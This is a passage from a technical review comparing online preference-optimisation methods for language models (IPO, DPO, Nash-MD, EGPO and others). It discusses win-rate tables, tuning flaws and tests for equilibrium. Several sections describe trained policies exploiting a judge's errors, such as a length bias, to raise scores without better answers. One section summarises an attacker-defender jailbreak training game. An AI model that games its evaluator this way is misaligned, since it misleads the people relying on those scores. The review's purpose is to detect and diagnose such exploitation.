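| **RL** | 20.9 | 22.2 | 27.3 | 27.1 | 27.2 | 50 |

Online IPO and IPO-MD are indistinguishable, and both clearly beat the rest. IPO's win rate against DPO was 10.8 points above 50%, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points between pairs of runs, so lucky seeds are unlikely to explain the lead. Online DPO and IPO also beat their offline versions by a wide margin. According to the paper, the set-up favours online training because the starting model already produces good summaries to learn from.

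The methods were tuned less evenly than it appears from the table. SLiC did best at τ = 10, the largest value in the search, so a larger value might have improved it. Nash-MD-PG used τ = 0.008, outside the paper's stated range of 0.1 to 10, while IPO-MD did best at τ = 1. Nash-MD-PG and IPO-MD share a fixed point at equal settings, so such different best values suggest that at least one of them stopped far from it. If so, the table compares optimisation procedures as much as objectives.

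The paper also selected the settings and checkpoints of the other five methods by their win rate against a fixed RL checkpoint, which makes the last column the least informative. The paper concludes that IPO and IPO-MD are closer to a Nash optimum than the other methods. The table supports only the weaker claim that they beat these opponents when PaLM 2 is the judge. A stronger opponent might beat them both, and PaLM 2's preferences define a different game from the one used in training.

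### Six online methods on safety prompts

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-2-2B as the policy and another as a pairwise judge. They trained on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF for ten epochs, with τ = 0.1 and the same learning rate for every method. The table lists each method's best checkpoint, chosen by win rate against the reference policy, and how often EGPO's best checkpoint beat that checkpoint.

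| Method | Sampling temperature for pairs | Win rate against the reference | EGPO's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 2 | 77.4% | – |
| Nash-MD | 2 | 72.9% | 54.2% |
| Online IPO, approximately uniform pairs | 2 | 72.8% | 57.2% |
| Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO) | 1 | 71.9% | 52.1% |
| Online IPO, on-policy pairs | 1 | 66.8% | 64.8% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 1 | 55.2% | 73.6% |

Switching online IPO from on-policy pairs to high-temperature pairs raised its win rate against the reference by 6.0 points, and adding the extragradient step, which gives EGPO, raised it by another 4.6. More than half of EGPO's lead over ordinary online IPO therefore came from how it sampled pairs. Sampling may also explain part of the gap between Nash-MD and Nash-MD-PG, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the form of the loss.

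The ranking depends on when training stops. MPO scored 58.5% against the reference after six epochs and 71.9% after seven, then fell to 66.3% by the tenth. A comparison after six epochs would have put MPO well behind both versions of online IPO. EGPO's lead is less sensitive to the stopping point, because EGPO had already reached 74.4% after three epochs.

The evaluation scored these checkpoints with the same judge used to train them. This is a reasonable test of optimisation, because it measures success in the game the methods were meant to solve, but it can't detect flaws in the judge. The evaluation used only 100 prompts, with ten responses each. If a method's win rate varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points, its average has a standard error of 2 points, and EGPO's lead over MPO would be within noise. Training responses were limited to 64 tokens, so longer answers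 are untested.

### Why the two studies can't be pooled

A win rate depends on the opponent, the judge and the set of prompts, and the two studies share none of these, so IPO's 79.1% against an RL model can't be compared directly with EGPO's 77.4% against a fine-tuned reference. The studies also use method names differently. "Online IPO" in the summarisation study corresponds only to the version with on-policy pairs in the safety study.

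The two studies share one comparison, between online IPO with on-policy pairs and Nash-MD-PG. Online IPO won in both, 62.1% of the time on summarisation and 62.3% on safety prompts. The near-identical figures are a coincidence, because one study trained Nash-MD-PG at τ = 0.008 and the other at τ = 0.1. The safety study did not include DPO.

The studies either tuned each method separately or gave every method the same settings, and neither approach shows which objective is better. Separate tuning favours methods that had a wider or luckier search, while shared settings favour methods that happen to suit them, especially as the same τ can impose penalties of different effective strength. With a single judge, it is also unclear whether a method won by producing better answers or by producing more of some feature that the judge rewards.

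### A reversal without a cycle

MPO won slightly less often than Nash-MD against the reference (71.9% versus 72.9%) but beat Nash-MD directly, winning 52.7% of the time. Zhou and colleagues infer from these results that the judge's preferences are non-transitive, but the results contain no cycle, because MPO beats Nash-MD and both beat the reference.

The pattern does conflict with giving each policy a single Bradley–Terry score, which would predict that MPO wins just under 49% of the time against Nash-MD. But a policy is a distribution over responses, and average win rates between policies may not fit such scores even if judges rank all the individual responses consistently. For example, treat each of three dice as a policy that gives one of three responses with equal probability, and suppose every judge always prefers the response with the higher number.

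| Policy | Its three responses |
|---|---|
| Red | 2, 4, 9 |
| Green | 1, 6, 8 |
| Blue | 3, 5, 7 |

Red beats Green in five of the nine possible pairings, because 2 and 4 each beat 1, and 9 beats all three of Green's responses. Green beats Blue and Blue beats Red, also in five of nine pairings each. The three policies form a cycle even though the responses have a strict order from 1 to 9.

The MPO pattern is just as easy to produce. If a reference policy gives response 0 half the time and response 4.5 the other half, Red beats it 67% of the time and Green beats it 83%, yet Red beats Green 56% of the time. Averaging over prompts can cause the same reversals, because one policy may win narrowly on most prompts and lose heavily on a few.

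To find out whether a judge's preferences are cyclic, a developer has to take three individual responses to one prompt, have the judge compare each pair in both orders, and check for a cycle. If each verdict were a coin toss, a quarter of triples would form cycles, so the developer has to repeat binary verdicts enough times to rule out chance. Ten responses to each of 100 prompts give 12,000 triples, which is enough to estimate how common cycles are, though triples from the same prompt are not independent.

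The dice also show that a policy can be unbeaten in a tournament between trained policies and still be far from the equilibrium over all responses. If players may choose only Red, Green or Blue, choosing each a third of the time is an equilibrium, but a policy that always answers 9 beats that mixture 94% of the time.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Tiapkin and colleagues obtained the opposite ranking of DPO and IPO. In the Gemma-3-4B experiment that tested Nash Prox, online DPO beat online IPO 52.8% of the time under the separate judge, with a 99.9% margin of error of 1.7 points. IPO and DPO did about equally well against the starting model, winning 93.6% and 93.3% of the time. They left out Nash-MD and EGPO because the available implementations would have needed roughly 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration.

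In the synthetic games from the same paper, DPO did far worse than IPO. These games have preferences that no Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce, and the paper measured how much each policy lost to its best-responding opponent, averaged over 25 seeds. Online DPO diverged. Online IPO did better, though not steadily, and Nash Prox did best. This metric tests for the regularised equilibrium, which is not DPO's target. The language model was scored by win rate under another judge, where DPO's different target did not put it at a disadvantage, so the choice of metric can change which loss performs better.

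*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) compares objectives in a different kind of game, in which an attacker model rewrites prompts to mislead a defender model and both train at once. The two models have separate goals, and their payoffs don't add up to a constant. DPO-MD and IPO-MD use different losses, but both draw responses from a moving average of the model's parameters. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, uses numerical ratings instead of pairwise judgements. The results below are for a defender based on Qwen2.5-7B. Higher is better in the first two columns. The last three give the percentage of harmful prompts that produced a harmful answer.

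| Training | IFBench | Arena-Hard | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-MD | 30.7 | 61.3 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| IPO-MD | 29.2 | 64.4 | 4.7 | 7.8 | 13.0 |
| GRPO | 29.3 | 51.5 | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| DPO-MD, responses rated separately | 29.2 | 56.3 | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| DPO loss, responses from the current model | 27.3 | 60.6 | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

Changing the loss from logistic to squared moved no score by more than about three points, whereas changing the judge moved the WildJailbreak score by 22 points and changing the source of the responses moved it by 41. The comparison with GRPO therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. When DPO-MD also used separate ratings, its HarmBench score was almost as bad as GRPO's.

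DPO and IPO give similar results because they start training in the same way. All log-ratio gaps are zero at first, so both losses push the log-probability of every winner up and that of every loser down, with the same weight for each pair. At τ = 0.1, which Paulus and colleagues used for both, IPO's push disappears when the gap reaches 5, while DPO's has weakened by only about a quarter at that point. Runs of at most 1,000 steps that keep most gaps small will therefore give similar models, even if the two losses would eventually lead to different policies.

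Together, the comparisons don't show that either online DPO or online IPO is better in general. The trials of round-based methods don't identify a generally better method either, since their rankings also changed with the model and benchmark. A developer therefore has to check the policy that a particular run produced.

### Testing against several opponents

To check a trained policy, the developer first fixes the judge, the prompts and the sampling settings, including the temperature. The developer then measures the policy's win rates against the reference policy, several earlier checkpoints, a run with another seed and a policy trained by another method. With five opponents, 1,000 prompts and each pair of responses judged in both orders, this takes 10,000 judgements. The standard error of each win rate is at most about 1.6 percentage points.

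Comparing a policy only with the reference is a poor test, because a best response to the reference can score higher than an equilibrium policy. Comparing it with earlier checkpoints helps detect circling. If checkpoint 30 beats 20 and 20 beats 10, but 10 beats 30, the policy has not steadily improved. The dice example shows that this pattern can occur without cyclic preferences between responses, so identifying the cause still requires the response-level test.

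The code is also worth checking. Zhou and colleagues found that the Nash-MD trainer in version 0.13.0 of the TRL library sampled from the wrong policy when training used adapters (small sets of added weights). Such a mistake changes the opponent, and therefore the policy at which training stops, without producing an error message.

### Training a best response

A stronger test trains an adversary for the sole purpose of beating the policy.

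1. Freeze the policy π and start the adversary from a copy of π or of the reference.
2. For each prompt, sample one response from the adversary and one from π, and have the judge compare them.
3. Update the adversary to raise its win rate, using reinforcement learning or the generalised IPO loss with π as the fixed opponent.
4. Pick the adversary's best checkpoint on one set of prompts and measure its win rate w on another.

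The best possible opponent wins at least as often as the trained adversary, so the duality gap of the original game is at least 2w − 1. Ignoring sampling error, an adversary win rate of 60% means the gap is at least 0.20. Step 4 uses separate prompts because the highest of several noisy measurements is usually an overestimate. If ten equally good checkpoints have independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the highest-scoring one will on average appear about 2.5 points better than it is.

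An adversary may win only 50% of the time because its own training failed, rather than because the policy is at equilibrium. Training another adversary the same way against the reference policy provides a control. If that adversary wins 75% of the time and the one facing the trained policy wins 51%, the 51% is evidence that the trained policy is near equilibrium. If the adversary wins only 52% against the reference policy, the test is too weak to support any conclusion.

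For the regularised game, the adversary must also pay for its distance from the reference policy μ. The bound on the gap becomes

2[w − 1/2 − τ KL(π′, μ) + τ KL(π, μ)],

where π′ is the adversary. Suppose w = 0.60 and τ = 0.1, and the KL divergences are 4 for the adversary and 3 for the policy. The bound is then zero. The same adversary proves a clear weakness in the original game and none in the regularised one, so the developer has to decide beforehand which equilibrium the policy was meant to approach.

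Another test, which requires no adversary training, is to sample eight responses from the policy and let the judge choose the best. If judges rank responses consistently and without ties, the chosen response beats a fresh one from the same policy 8/9 of the time. A model whose answers still vary in quality will therefore be far from an equilibrium of the original game, even if it beats every other model available.

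### A second judge, length and diversity

All of these win rates depend on the judge, so the developer should repeat the main comparisons with a judge that was not used in training. The adversary's responses are the most useful ones to test this way. If the adversary wins 70% of the time under the training judge but 45% under the second, it is probably exploiting errors in the training judge rather than giving better answers. Two language models trained on similar data can share a bias, so a small sample of human judgements is still worthwhile.

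The experiment by Paulus and colleagues shows why a rising score is not enough to establish that a policy has improved. When the judge rated responses separately, validation rewards looked higher than with pairwise judging, but benchmark results were worse. The two sets of rewards came from different judges and were not comparable. Paulus and colleagues suspect that separate ratings made it easier for training to exploit the judge's mistakes.

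Length is the easiest such bias to check. Besides recording the average length, the developer can recompute the win rate using only pairs of answers whose lengths differ by less than 10%. If the overall win rate is 60% but the length-matched rate is 50%, length could account for the whole gain. This filter is imperfect because an answer is sometimes longer for a good reason.

To measure diversity, the developer draws several responses per prompt and estimates how often two of them make the same points. Low diversity can be correct, since the original equilibrium always gives the same response when a Condorcet winner exists. It becomes a concern if the adversary or the reference produces a response that beats the repeated one.

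### Checking the distance from the reference

The average of log(π(y)/μ(y)) over the policy's own responses estimates its KL divergence from the reference. For the regularised game this number has a known limit. The equilibrium must do at least as well as the reference after both pay their penalties, so

KL(π_τ, μ) ≤ [P(π_τ ≻ μ) − 1/2]/τ.

With EGPO's τ of 0.1 and win rate of 77.4%, the limit on divergence is about 2.7 per response. A policy with the same win rate but a divergence of 20 would be much too far over the limit to be at the regularised equilibrium.

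A more detailed test uses the fixed-point equation. The developer samples 16 responses to a prompt, judges all 120 pairs and estimates each response's win rate against the others. At equilibrium, a plot of win rate against log(π(y)/μ(y)) is a straight line with slope τ. A steeper line means the policy has not moved as far from μ as the preferences justify, and a flatter line means it has moved too far.

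The same equation suggests that the online IPO policy in the summarisation experiments was not at the regularised equilibrium for τ = 1. At that τ, the equilibrium can change the relative probability of two responses from its value under the reference policy by at most a factor of e. Its win rate against any opponent can then exceed the reference policy's by at most 24.5 points, whichever judge is used. Online IPO beat the RL model 79.1% of the time at τ = 1. If it had been at equilibrium, the starting model, which is the reference policy, would have had to beat the RL model at least 54.6% of the time. This is unlikely, because the RL model was chosen for its performance against the starting model. Either training overshot the equilibrium, or some detail of the code or the sampling made the effective τ smaller.

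### Which choice to revisit

Several causes can produce the same symptom, so the last column gives the choice to test first.

| Result of the checks | Likely cause | Choice to revisit |
|---|---|---|
| High win rate against the reference, but losses to other trained policies | Training found a best response to a fixed opponent | Source of the opponent's responses |
| Older checkpoints beat newer ones under the training judge | The update circles or is unstable | Step size first, then the update rule or a larger τ |
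| The adversary wins under both judges | The policy is still far from equilibrium | Length of training, coverage of the sampled pairs |
| Win rate rises under the training judge and falls under the second | Training exploits errors in the judge | Preference model, then τ or the number of reference updates |
| Responses grow longer while the length-matched win rate stays flat | The judge favours length | Judge and selection of training pairs |
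| The model repeats one response, and another response beats it | The policy collapsed too early | Larger τ, more varied pairs, or a squared loss instead of a logistic one |
| KL divergence exceeds the limit for the regularised game | Training overshot, or the effective τ is too small | Step size and the scale of the loss |
| KL divergence and the gain over the reference are both close to zero | The penalty is too strong or training stopped too early | Smaller τ or more steps |
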